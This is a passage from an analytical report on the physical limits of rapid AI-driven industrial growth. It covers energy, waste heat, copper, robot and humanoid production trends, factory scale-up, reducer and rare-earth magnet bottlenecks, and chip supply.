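The world uses energy at an average rate of about 18 terawatts (TW), or 18 trillion watts. At Binder's 40 watts per square metre, solar panels covering an area the size of Sweden could supply that much. Covering all land would supply about 6,000 TW, which is 333 times as much. If the panel area doubled every year, it would grow from the size of Sweden to all land in about 8.4 years.

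This is an upper limit, because it assumes that Antarctica is as sunny as a good solar site and leaves no room for farms, forests or cities. Storage also wastes some electricity, so the system needs a third to a half more panels, which lowers the limit by about half a doubling.

Materials would probably run short first. Binder's design uses caesium and iodine, and current reserves of both would run out by about 100 TW, after two and a half doublings. Seawater could supply more iodine, and he thinks a design without caesium should be possible. Copper is a more serious constraint. The 6,000 TW system would need 5.3 billion tonnes, slightly more than all the copper in known and undiscovered deposits. Binder concludes that copper would limit growth only when panels cover most of the land, but this is true only if miners find and extract all the undiscovered copper. Known deposits alone would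 run out at about 1,700 TW.

While the system doubles every month, only a small share of the panels needs replacing because nearly all of them are new. Once growth stops, the whole system has to be replaced every year because the panels wear out so quickly. Without recycling, maintaining 6,000 TW of capacity would then take 5.3 billion tonnes of new copper a year, 230 times what mines produce now.

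Nuclear power, or fusion if it becomes practical, would take up far less land, but its waste heat would warm the Earth. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 TW of sunlight, so today's energy use adds only 0.015% to the heat it must radiate. After six more doublings, energy use would be about 1,200 TW, or 1% of the sunlight absorbed. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is 2.4 watts per square metre, about 60% of the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Temperatures would eventually rise by nearly 2°C, even with no greenhouse gas emissions. At 6,000 TW, the rise would be about 9°C.

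Solar power adds less heat, because the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, but panels still add some when they are darker than the ground they cover. Pale desert reflects about 30% of sunlight and a dark panel about 10%. In a desert that receives 200 watts per square metre, a panel therefore absorbs 40 watts per square metre more than the sand did, which is as much as it delivers in electricity. On dark ground, a panel adds almost no heat. People could offset some of the heat by making other surfaces more reflective, or move the most energy-hungry industries into space.

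Waste heat and land limit energy use to roughly six to eight doublings. More efficient machines would raise this limit only a little, because the energy needed to make basic materials such as iron and aluminium can fall by only about half.

### The case for binding limits

The physicist Tom Murphy used waste heat to argue against endless growth in *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011). He assumed energy use grows by 2.3% a year, or tenfold per century. At that rate, waste heat alone would make the Earth's surface hot enough to boil water after about 400 years. Better technology can't prevent this, because the heat comes from using the energy, whatever the source.

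Murphy's physics is sound, and it applies even more to an industrial explosion than to ordinary growth. Four centuries of growth at 2.3% a year amount to about 13 doublings, which would take 13 years at one doubling a year. The argument concerns how large an economy on Earth can get, so it is a good reason to reject forecasts of 20 or 30 doublings of all industry on Earth. But it gives no reason to doubt that the first few doublings could be fast, and six would already multiply energy use 64-fold.

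In *Energy Transitions* (2010), the energy historian Vaclav Smil shows that new fuels have always taken decades to spread. Coal took about 60 years, from 1840 to 1900, to grow from 5% to half of the world's energy supply, and oil and natural gas grew more slowly. A new fuel needs its own mines or wells, transport and engines, and owners of existing equipment prefer to keep using it until it wears out.

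Old equipment would matter much less in an economy that doubled every year. If all new supply were solar, solar power would provide half the energy after one doubling and 97% after five, even if no coal plants closed. Smil's examples also come from economies with a limited supply of workers, so they can't show how quickly robots could build a new energy system. They are better evidence about the first doubling, when most of the builders, factories and permits would still come from today's economy. Even Binder's planner, who makes no mistakes, needs about four years to double the electricity supply for the first time.

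An article in the magazine Nautilus raises a related objection to the idea of robot factories spreading across the Nevada desert. Firms can't expand production of one advanced product without expanding the mines, transport and other industries that supply it. This is correct, but Binder's growth rates already account for it. The objection is strongest against estimates based only on the price of a robot.

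Supplies of energy and minerals are already slow to expand in some cases. In the United States, new power plants often wait years for a grid connection, and data centres now compete with other customers for electricity. Utilities hesitate to build for data centres that may never open, so some regulators want developers to guarantee payment in advance. Copper supply has also been slow to respond to higher prices. According to Flanagan, the average American price rose by 14% to a record in 2025, mostly because of uncertainty about tariffs, yet world mine production stayed at 23 million tonnes. American production fell by 5% because several mines had poorer ore or had to shut down processing plants.

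Robots could dig and build faster, but they would not by themselves shorten the wait for permits or persuade an investor to open a mine before there is demand for its copper. These delays could easily add years to the start of an industrial explosion. The delays would matter less later if governments and investors expected rapid growth and planned for it.

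## How many robots there are and what they can do

Binder's estimate that an economy could double in about a year applies only once machines can do every job. The number of factory robots now doubles about every seven years. Production of humanoids has been doubling about every six months, but it started from almost nothing, and most humanoids can't yet do much useful work.

### Robots in factories

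The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, counts industrial robots every year. According to its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, the global stock grew by 9% in 2025 to a record 5 million. The stock had more than doubled in seven years, so the last doubling took a little under seven years, slightly longer than the six years Davidson and Hadshar reported in 2025. At 9% a year, the next doubling would take eight years.

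Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before. Sözcü's *Dünyada fabrikalarda çalışan robot sayısı rekor kırdı*, a Turkish newspaper report on the same data, puts the figures more exactly at 603,000 installed and 5.08 million in use. The number in use rose 9%, or about 420,000, so roughly 180,000 old robots must have dropped out of the count.

The 11% rise in installations in 2025 also overstates the recent trend. IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) put installations in 2024 at 542,000, 2% below the 2022 peak, so installations in 2025 were only about 9% above their level three years earlier.

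Almost all of last year's growth came from China, which installed 354,000 robots, 20% more than in 2024. The rest of the world installed just under 250,000, about the same as the year before. Installations rose by 12% in the United States but fell by 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany.

Most of these machines are robotic arms, because the IFR counts only reprogrammable machines that can manipulate things along at least three axes. Driverless trucks and automated chemical plants do physical work too, but they aren't counted in the 5 million.

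### Production of each type

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates how many robots of each type companies made in 2025. The last column converts the report's doubling times into yearly growth.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of production, 2022–2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 300% |
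| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | 130% |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years | 9% |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | 22% |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 29% |

The totals are a poor guide to how much physical labour robots can supply. Most wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, so vacuum cleaners and drones would make up most of a count of all the world's robots. The estimate for arms is slightly below the IFR's figure of 603,000, published five months later.

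Denain and Rivière consider the trend for quadrupeds more reliable than the one for humanoids. Quadrupeds have an established use in inspection, security and surveillance, and Chinese manufacturers have cut prices by more than 90% compared with the American company Boston Dynamics, to about $1,600 for the cheapest models. Quadrupeds show how quickly production of a complicated walking machine can grow once it is cheap and has buyers. But quadrupeds that patrol factories with cameras don't replace the people who make things there.

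### The humanoid boom

The number of humanoid robots is uncertain. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* reports sales of about 7,000 in 2025, counting only robots taller than 140 cm sold for commercial and professional use. This count can include robots without legs but excludes consumer and military models, according to *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* cites 14,400 shipments by Chinese producers, about 80% of the world total, which implies roughly 18,000 worldwide.

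The six-month doubling time seems to have held into 2026. AgiBot, a Chinese company, told the state-run Global Times that it had shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of the year. It cited a market research firm's estimate that this was 43.1% of the world total, which implies a total of about 22,500. If production was 16,000 in 2025 and doubled every six months, companies made about 5,300 humanoids in the first half of 2025 and 10,700 in the second, and would have made about 21,300 in the first half of 2026. That is close to 22,500, although the 2025 and 2026 figures come from different organisations that may not count the same robots.

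This growth is weak evidence that humanoids will become a large workforce. As Denain and Rivière point out, it is much easier to go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million. A company can make its first thousand robots in a workshop with parts that suppliers already have in stock.

A bigger problem is that, according to Denain and Rivière, most people who buy humanoids want them for research or marketing. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions, or to companies that use them to collect data for AI models. Such demand can grow quickly for a few years without any robot replacing a worker. Tesla, for example, plans to use 10,000 to 20,000 of its own humanoids to practise tasks and produce training data, which is about as many as were made worldwide in 2025.

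Some of the demand may also depend on governments. Chinese regulators have slowed stock market listings by humanoid companies while they examine whether revenue from state-backed projects reflects real commercial demand, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector*. An academic quoted by the Global Times sees a shift from demonstrations and pilot projects to ordinary commercial use, but the article gives no figures for how many robots have made that shift.

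Denain and Rivière still give the trend some weight. Humanoid production is growing faster than production of many other products did at a similar stage, and companies have not yet invested much in automated production lines. If humanoids became useful, investment in those lines could keep production growing quickly even after research demand levelled off.

### Targets and deliveries

A factory's capacity, the number of robots it could make in a year if everything worked as planned, can be far above its output. The American company Agility Robotics built a factory, RoboFab, with a stated target of 10,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière estimate that it makes 150 to 500 a year, or 1.5% to 5% of the target.

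Tesla has set the largest targets, for a humanoid called Optimus. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that it would make 5,000 of the robots in 2025, a target it probably missed, according to techyes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*. In October 2025, Tesla planned to show a third version by March 2026 and to have a production line for a million robots a year by the end of 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call*. In July 2026, Tesla told investors that it had begun building the Optimus line at its factory in Fremont, California, and expected production to start later that year.

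Tesla announced on 21 October 2026 that it had started producing its Optimus robot, but it published neither the number made nor a price (Infobae, *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus*, 2026). It has not disclosed orders or revenue either (易, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, 2026).

| Company | Target | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 5,000 robots made in 2025 | Probably missed |
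| Tesla | Third version on show by March 2026 | Newest version still not on public show |
| Tesla | Line for a million robots a year by the end of 2026 | Most equipment in place |
| Tesla | Production under way by the end of 2026 | Started, output undisclosed |
| Agility | 10,000 robots a year | 150–500 a year |

Tesla has come much closer to its targets for equipment than to its targets for robots. Musk now wants Tesla to make 20,000 robots a week, or about a million a year, by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). If Tesla were making 100 a week in October 2026, it would have to double production every eight weeks to reach that rate. Musk expects slow growth at first. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and he says output will depend on whichever part is hardest to supply. Tesla doesn't plan to deliver any robots to other companies until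 late 2027.

Chinese companies have delivered far more. AgiBot had made 20,000 humanoids by September 2026. In the first half of that year, it shipped 9,700 robots and had revenue of nearly 2 billion yuan (about $300 million), or about $31,000 per robot. The average price was probably lower, because some of the revenue may have come from other products or services. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000, which already looks realistic. But he also assumes that each robot does the work of four people, and nobody has shown that AgiBot's robots can do that.

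Unitree, another Chinese company, makes both humanoids and quadrupeds. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 56% higher than a year earlier, a doubling time of about 19 months. This is much slower than the growth in the number of humanoids worldwide, perhaps because prices are falling or other companies are growing faster.

### What robots do in paid use

Robots that carry goods have the clearest commercial use outside factory production lines. Companies sold 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025, 21% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics. At that rate, sales would double in about 3.6 years. The growth rate is approximate because the figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers that changes from year to year.

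Humanoids are much further behind. The IFR describes impressive pilot projects, but finds that most current uses are specialised and often need a remote human operator. It also lists high training and maintenance costs, unsettled safety standards and the lack of a strong business case, especially in industry. Carmakers were among the first to try humanoids, and Bieller says they are testing "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" in their plants.

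A robot with a full-time remote operator adds no labour, although it may let someone work from a safer or cheaper place. If a robot needs a person's help for only three minutes of every hour, one person can look after at most 20 robots, and fewer if several need help at once, so supervision could still limit the growth of physical labour.

Reliability has a similar effect. If a robot succeeds at each step of a job 99% of the time, it completes a 20-step job without a mistake only 82% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so 98% of the time. A video of one successful run doesn't show which of these rates a robot achieves, and neither do sales figures. The useful measurements are how fast a robot works over a whole shift, how often it fails, how often a person has to step in, and how long it runs before it needs repair.

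Whether a machine soon repays its cost (premise 3) also depends on its speed and service life. Davidson and Hadshar's five-month payback assumes a $100,000 humanoid that produces twice as much per hour as a person. At half a person's hourly output, the robot would earn $60,000 a year and take 20 months to repay its price, and it would never do so if it wore out sooner.

Musk identifies the same problems in Optimus. On the October call he said that Tesla still had to make it safe, reliable and durable, and that a lot of AI work remained before it would be useful at tasks without a fixed sequence of instructions. He expects to solve these problems by about the end of 2027. That date deserves little weight given his earlier targets, but his list of problems is more credible because he has no reason to exaggerate them.

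### Is the problem in the hands or the software?

Moravec's paradox suggests that grip and touch should be among the last human skills machines acquire. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that humanoids won't learn dexterity from videos of people at work, because a video doesn't record touch. It shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or how a person feels a cup start to slip.

Tesla's executives say that they have settled most of the mechanical and electrical design of the Optimus robot, but that the hands remain the hardest part. The difficulties include the hands' custom gears, structure and durability. Denain and Rivière report that each hand has about 50 actuators, the devices that move its joints. Lambert reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026) that the Chinese carmaker XPeng and Boston Dynamics face the same obstacles.

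Denain and Rivière doubt that hands will hold robots back so much. They note that better software has often made up for simple hardware. For instance, the American company Physical Intelligence has robots that do high-precision tasks with simple grippers. They add that the first large markets, such as warehouses and light manufacturing, don't need a hand as capable as a person's.

Remote control can help show whether a robot is limited by its hands or its software. If a person can do a job through a robot's hands, the hands are good enough for that job and the robot lacks the software to control them. The IFR's finding that many humanoids need remote operators therefore suggests that software limits at least some of the work they do now. The finding doesn't show what limits robots in jobs that remote operators can't do either, and a hand that can do a job may still break after a month.

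Unitree also seems to treat software as the main obstacle. Its research spending in the third quarter of 2026 was three and a half times that of a year earlier, and the company attributes the increase partly to AI models and the computing power to train them. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, now expects a breakthrough in AI for physical tasks within one to three years, after earlier saying it could take up to ten, according to 聯合新聞網's *上市後首份季報 宇樹科技第3季淨利潤年降17.3%*. His forecast is weaker evidence than the company's spending because he sells robots.

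Tesla's training plan partly addresses Brooks's objection. The company intends to train its robots with videos, demonstrations by people and practice on real objects. A robot that handles real objects can record forces that video doesn't capture, if its hands have good enough sensors. No one knows whether this will produce humanlike dexterity, because no company has yet trained humanoids on the scale Tesla plans.

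Software has probably been the main limit on which tasks robots can do, while hardware has limited how long and how cheaply they can do them. An industrial explosion needs progress on both. Simple grippers might be enough for a large box-moving business, but full automation also includes wiring, repairing and assembling small parts, and some of these tasks may need much better hands.

### Signs of a feedback loop

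Denain and Rivière observe that robotic arms already help to make other robots, but this has not yet led to faster growth in the number of robots. The stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025, slightly below its average of just over 10% a year over the previous seven years.

Humanoids contribute even less to their own production. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, so even at its target of 10,000 robots a year, the factory would need one worker for every 20 robots it made annually, not counting the people who make the parts. Infobae reports that the first Optimus robots are going into Tesla's training programme before doing any productive work in its factories.

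That programme, called Optimus Academy, is the nearest thing to a feedback loop so far. Robots practise tasks, Tesla uses the data to improve the AI model that controls them, and the next robots start with the better model, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. Farboodi and colleagues model a similar loop, but they assume that data is a free by-product of useful work. Tesla has to build robots just to collect data until they are good enough for customers to pay for their work. The 10,000 to 20,000 robots would cost $200 million to $400 million at the price of about $20,000 each that Musk has suggested, which iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana* notes is unconfirmed.

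Humanoids are still too few to affect the total robot stock, so its lack of acceleration is not strong evidence against a later explosion. If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would overtake installations of industrial robots during 2028. But companies could achieve that growth by hiring more people and buying more parts, without using any robot labour. A clearer sign that a feedback loop had started would be robots reducing the human labour needed to build each new robot.

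## How fast factories and parts suppliers could expand

Until robots can do most of the work of making robots, people will have to build and staff the factories. Two studies estimate how fast people could expand production if humanoids became able to do most manual jobs, but not when humanoids will become that capable. In a January 2025 post, *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd estimates that industry could be making about a billion humanoids a year in under five years. In their April 2026 report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière find 5 to 10 million a year plausible three years after demand takes off.

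### Converting car factories

Todd bases his estimate on weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kg each weigh 135 billion kg. If converted car plants could produce half that weight in humanoids of about 80 kg each, they would make about 840 million robots a year, which he rounds to a billion. He takes the five years from the Second World War, when carmakers switched to planes and tanks within a few years. If car plants can't make robots, he expects growth to take much longer. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes about 17 doublings, or 17 years at one doubling a year.

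Todd expects robots to sell in large numbers because they would be very cheap to run. He starts from a price of $100,000 per robot. If the price falls by 20% each time production doubles, it would be about $10,000 after a thousandfold increase in production. A robot that works around the clock for three years would then cost about 40 cents an hour, or 80 cents with maintenance, and electricity would add 3 cents. Computing costs much more at first, up to $10 an hour, but Todd assumes that AI algorithms become three times as efficient every year, which would cut this to about a cent after six years. The total would then be under $1 an hour, and perhaps under 20 cents if the price of a robot fell to $2,000.

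One reader objected that Todd had underestimated maintenance. An average American car covers 45,000 miles in three years, but a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million in that time and need roughly 22 times as much maintenance. On that basis, maintaining a robot would cost more than twice its price every year, or about $2.50 an hour for a $10,000 robot. Todd conceded that his estimate of hardware costs might be too low by a factor of two. Either way, the robot would be much cheaper than a worker in a rich country.

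The objections to the weight comparison are more serious. A humanoid has far more motors and joints per kilogram than a car, so each kilogram takes more work. Todd accepted that this could reasonably halve the estimate. People would also still want cars, and converting only half the car plants would halve the estimate again, to about 210 million robots a year. Another reader pointed out that going from 10,000 robots to a billion in five years requires tenfold growth every year. By that reader's rough estimate, American production of combat aircraft grew tenfold over one or two years early in the war, then slowed to about a doubling each year.

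### Growth in past emergencies

Denain and Rivière collected production figures from cases where war suddenly raised demand. The table shows the factor by which output grew each year before and after the demand shock. The last column divides the factor after the shock by the factor before it.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
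| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| Small video-guided drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

They use a range of 1.4 to 2.2, based on the cases they consider most comparable, which exclude rubber and drones. The rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing, even with wartime urgency and huge government spending. The drone figure of 32% a year is hard to interpret, because output rose from small workshops to more than 2 million drones a year, which suggests much faster growth.

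Denain and Rivière multiply the current growth of robot production by the ratios in this range. Production of quadrupeds now grows about 2.3-fold a year, so a demand shock would raise this to between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold, a doubling time of five to seven months. For established types such as drones, wheeled robots and robotic arms, they estimate a doubling time of 10 to 16 months. This is slightly optimistic for arms, whose production now takes eight years to double and would take about 20 months at the low end of the range.

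The estimate for humanoids assumes the shock comes at the end of 2027, when companies are making 200,000 a year and production is doubling every nine months. Growth then speeds up to 3.5-fold to 5.5-fold a year, which brings production to roughly 10 to 30 million a year after three years.

To reach the top of that range, humanoid production would have to grow faster for three years than any product in the table did. The method also assumes that a shock multiplies whatever growth an industry already had, and six cases are too few to test this. Demand for robots that could replace most manual workers might be much larger than demand for tanks or shells was, and this would attract more investment. But robot companies can't order whole industries to switch products, as wartime governments could.

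### Building and staffing the factories

Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory in China would take six to nine months with no limit on spending, although 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, so converting an existing car plant is faster. Ford converted a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

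Tesla is replacing the Model S and Model X lines at its factory in Fremont, California, with a line for humanoid robots. It removed the old lines in 46 days, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026), a Russian news report. Most of the new line is in place, but *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that Musk expects to need "a year, maybe longer" to reach the planned rate of a million robots a year. Installing the equipment therefore seems to take less time than getting it to work at full speed. The six to ten months for a conversion don't include the time needed to reach full speed.

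Denain and Rivière base their estimate of factory space on Agility's RoboFab, which covers 70,000 square feet and is meant to make 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume it could make 60% of that, or about 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year. At that rate, making 10 million a year would take about 110 million square feet (10 square kilometres), which they compare to 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them all would take 40,000 construction workers, at 2,000 per factory.

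Denain and Rivière estimate that another 40,000 to 120,000 people would run the factories, based on staffing at battery and car plants. This estimate may be much too low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and at the same ratio of staff to floor space, the factories would need nearly 800,000 workers. Denain and Rivière expect larger factories to need fewer people per robot. But even 800,000 workers is small for world industry, and most of the jobs don't require advanced skills. A shortage of assembly workers is therefore unlikely to stop production from reaching 10 million robots a year.

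### Reducers and other scarce parts

An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer is a precision gearbox that converts this into the slow, strong motion of a robot joint. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers.

Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each part by the number a humanoid needs. Reducers are the scarcest part, but most parts are plentiful. Factories make 7 billion cameras a year, for example, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them.

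| Type of reducer | Typical joints | Made per year | Needed per humanoid | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs and other load-bearing joints | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 humanoids |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 humanoids |
| Strain wave | Wrists and fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million humanoids |

A robot needs all three types, so the scarcest type limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the number made in 2025. If production kept doubling every six months, it would reach this limit around the end of 2027. The real limit is lower, because the calculation assumes that every reducer goes into a humanoid, and makers of robotic arms and other machines need them too.

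After reducers, the next limits are torque sensors, which measure the force at a joint, and high-resolution encoders, which measure its position. Current output of each would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year. Output of planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a strong push or pull, would be enough for 1.5 million, and output of servo motors for about 4.5 million.

If Tesla's line in Fremont made a million robots a year with the parts in the table, it would use twice the world's current output of planetary and cycloidal reducers. Tesla designs its own gearboxes, so its robots may need a different mix of reducers, but Tesla or its suppliers would still have to build the capacity to make them.

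The robot in this calculation has fairly simple hands, and better ones would make the shortage worse. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* counts 28 actuators in the body of Tesla's Optimus and 50 more in its two hands together, while Denain and Rivière give about 50 for each hand. Even with the lower count, a robot would need 62 strain wave gears if every hand actuator used one, and current output would be enough for fewer than 200,000 robots a year. Finger gears are also much smaller than the robot's other gears, so existing factories may not be able to make them.

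Denain and Rivière think reducer production can grow quickly. Reducers require accuracy to within micrometres, while chips require nanometres, and reducers can be made without clean rooms. Chinese manufacturers are already investing heavily and accepting low profits, and their current plans are consistent with output doubling by 2028 and quadrupling by 2030. Denain and Rivière think output could plausibly rise 10- to 30-fold after a demand shock, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Over three years, that means growth of 2.2- to 3.1-fold a year, close to the growth in American fighter production during the war.

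McKinsey is less optimistic because making strain wave gears requires special tools and measuring equipment, and new suppliers must go through long testing before robot makers accept their products. It considers roller screws an even tighter bottleneck because few companies make them and designers have few alternatives. Neither study has data on how quickly suppliers could expand in an emergency. Today's output determines whether companies can make the first few hundred thousand robots, but the difficulty of expanding it matters more for reaching ten million.

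McKinsey also says that suppliers won't invest in high-volume production until they can count on large orders, but robot makers can't attract large orders until parts get cheaper. The parts of a humanoid now cost about $30,000 to $150,000, and actuators make up 40 to 60% of that. A demand shock would solve this by guaranteeing orders, but suppliers would still need time to install and test new equipment.

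### Production by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière give lower figures than the wartime comparisons alone would suggest because of the limits on factories and parts. If the shock came at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity, leaving only about two years of rapid growth in humanoid production. The table gives their estimates of yearly production by the end of 2030.

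| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Only if things go very well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Drone production could expand sooner because it doesn't depend on specially built factories. Quadrupeds have a head start over humanoids and need fewer small reducers. Making more than 15 million humanoids a year would probably require simple designs without dexterous hands, which might limit the jobs they could do.

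### Why the two estimates are so far apart

Todd's figure of a billion humanoids a year is 100 to 200 times the range that Denain and Rivière consider plausible. About a factor of ten comes from how they measure factory capacity. Todd compares robots with cars by weight, which implies that a converted plant could make more than nine robots for every car it used to make. Denain and Rivière use floor space and assume 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year. Car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot per year, so a converted plant would make about one robot for every car. At that rate, converting every car plant in the world would yield only about 80 million humanoids a year.

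Most of the remaining difference comes from the time allowed, which is five years for Todd and three for Denain and Rivière. If production of 5 to 10 million a year kept growing 3.5-fold annually for two more years, it would reach 60 to 125 million, a range that includes the 80 million estimated from floor space. The two approaches therefore give roughly the same result when both cover five years and measure factories in the same way.

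Floor space is probably the better measure, because assembly work depends more on the number of parts and joints than on weight. However, the figure for humanoids is based on RoboFab's target, and at its current output the factory makes fewer than 0.01 humanoids per square foot. Todd's calculation also sets no limit on the supply of parts, although he mentions that parts such as a particular sensor could become a bottleneck. Making a billion humanoids a year would require 2,000 times today's output of planetary and cycloidal reducers.

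### Rare-earth magnets

Neither study examines the supply of magnets. The motors in a humanoid's joints need neodymium magnets, which contain rare-earth elements, to be both strong and light. Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths but have only about a tenth of the strength, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain bottlenecks. A larger motor can make up for a weaker magnet, but if that motor is in the wrist, the elbow and shoulder have to lift the extra weight. Neodymium magnets in motors that run hot also need a little dysprosium or terbium to keep their strength.

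A humanoid contains about 4.5 kg of these magnets, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Războiul roboților humanoizi*. The figure may be high, because this Romanian article draws on a piece promoting an American rare-earth company. If it is right, making 10 million humanoids a year would require 45,000 tonnes of magnets annually, and making a billion a year would require 4.5 million tonnes.

China mines about 69% of the world's rare earths and does about 90% of the processing, according to McKinsey. Opening a mine elsewhere would therefore not be enough to avoid depending on China. NDTV Profit's *The US Cannot Break China's Grip On Robotics* reports that China dominates almost every step between the ore and the motor: concentrating the ore, separating it into individual oxides, turning these into metal, making an alloy and forming it into magnets.

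In April 2025, China began to require export licences for seven rare-earth elements, including dysprosium and terbium. Within weeks, Musk told investors that the restrictions had affected production of Optimus. That October, China announced much broader controls, which added five elements and covered foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the new controls for a year. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports that on 9 November 2026 China extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027.

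The licences from April 2025 were never part of the suspension and remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China has also suspended until 27 January a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. An analyst quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) says the general licensing requirements still apply to these minerals, as does a ban on sales to the American military.

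So far, the controls affect where companies can build robots more than how many the world can build. Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids and can buy magnets at home. American companies are more exposed, and Tesla still had problems with its supply of Chinese magnets in October 2026. From January 2027, the American government will tighten limits on the Defense Department's purchases of Chinese magnets, so military suppliers will compete with robot makers for magnets from elsewhere. It has also banned imports of Chinese humanoids and quadrupeds, according to NDTV Profit. But *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* (2026) finds that even robots assembled in the United States depend largely on foreign motors, sensors and wiring.

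Higher prices would make the supply of rare earths go only a little further. *Artificial Intelligence* cites an American government estimate that doubling the price would lead manufacturers to use 43% less of the heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium, in certain magnets. The same amount would then make about 1.75 times as many magnets. Recycling adds little for now, because companies collect less than 5% of old magnets. Making hundreds of times more humanoids would therefore require many new mines and processing plants, or motors that work well without rare earths.

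### Advanced chips

A robot needs computing power, either on board or in a data centre. McKinsey doesn't expect a shortage of chips for humanoids. Robot makers can buy standard computing modules, but the hard part is combining them into a system that reacts quickly and meets safety standards.

Millions of robots could strain the supply of AI chips, depending on how much computing each robot needs. Binder's central assumption is that a robot as capable as a person needs 10^15 operations a second. A server with eight AI chips provides about 30 times that, so 10 million robots would need about 330,000 servers, or 2.7 million chips. But this requirement is very uncertain. If each robot needed 100 times as much computing, the same 10 million robots would need 270 million chips.

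A shortage would also raise the cost of using robots. In Todd's figures, computing makes up more than 90% of an early robot's hourly cost. If a shortage doubled the price of computing from $10 an hour to $20, the robot would cost about as much as an American labourer who earns $40,000 a year.

The forum reader who raised chips as a bottleneck thought doubling production of the most advanced ones every year could be the main obstacle to an industrial explosion, because chipmaking is so complex and new capacity takes so long to build. Binder replied that companies can make up for long lead times by expanding production more. As with new mines, they would have to start building years before the demand arrives.

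Binder's answer works if companies foresee the demand and their suppliers can deliver the equipment. The second condition is harder to meet, because the companies that make chipmaking machines would have to expand first, and they have suppliers of their own. Another reader suggested that this mainly affects the newest chips, which require extremely complex machines to print their fine patterns, and that production of older chips would be much easier to expand. Robots can use older chips to control their motors, but large AI models run mostly on the newest ones. The first reader also conceded that chips might become the bottleneck only after several doublings.

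Nobody in this discussion has measured how fast chip production could grow. If companies see a chip shortage coming years ahead, they can probably shorten it by spending more, but spending can't do much about a surge in demand that arrives within months. Tesla is building its own chip plant in Austin and plans to start commissioning equipment there in 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026).

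### When robots help to build the factories

Denain and Rivière assume that people do all the work, and mostly leave out robots that build robots. They expect such robots to speed up production only after companies have deployed a large number of them.

Their own figures suggest why the effect would be small at first. Building and running the factories for 10 million humanoids a year would take between 80,000 and 840,000 people, and companies could hire that many. The real obstacles are the time needed to build factories and the supply of reducers, and extra workers wouldn't remove them. Todd also wrote that a robot workforce might make little difference early on, because human workers are plentiful. At a billion robots a year, assembly alone would require about 80 million workers at RoboFab's staffing ratio, so robot labour would matter a great deal.

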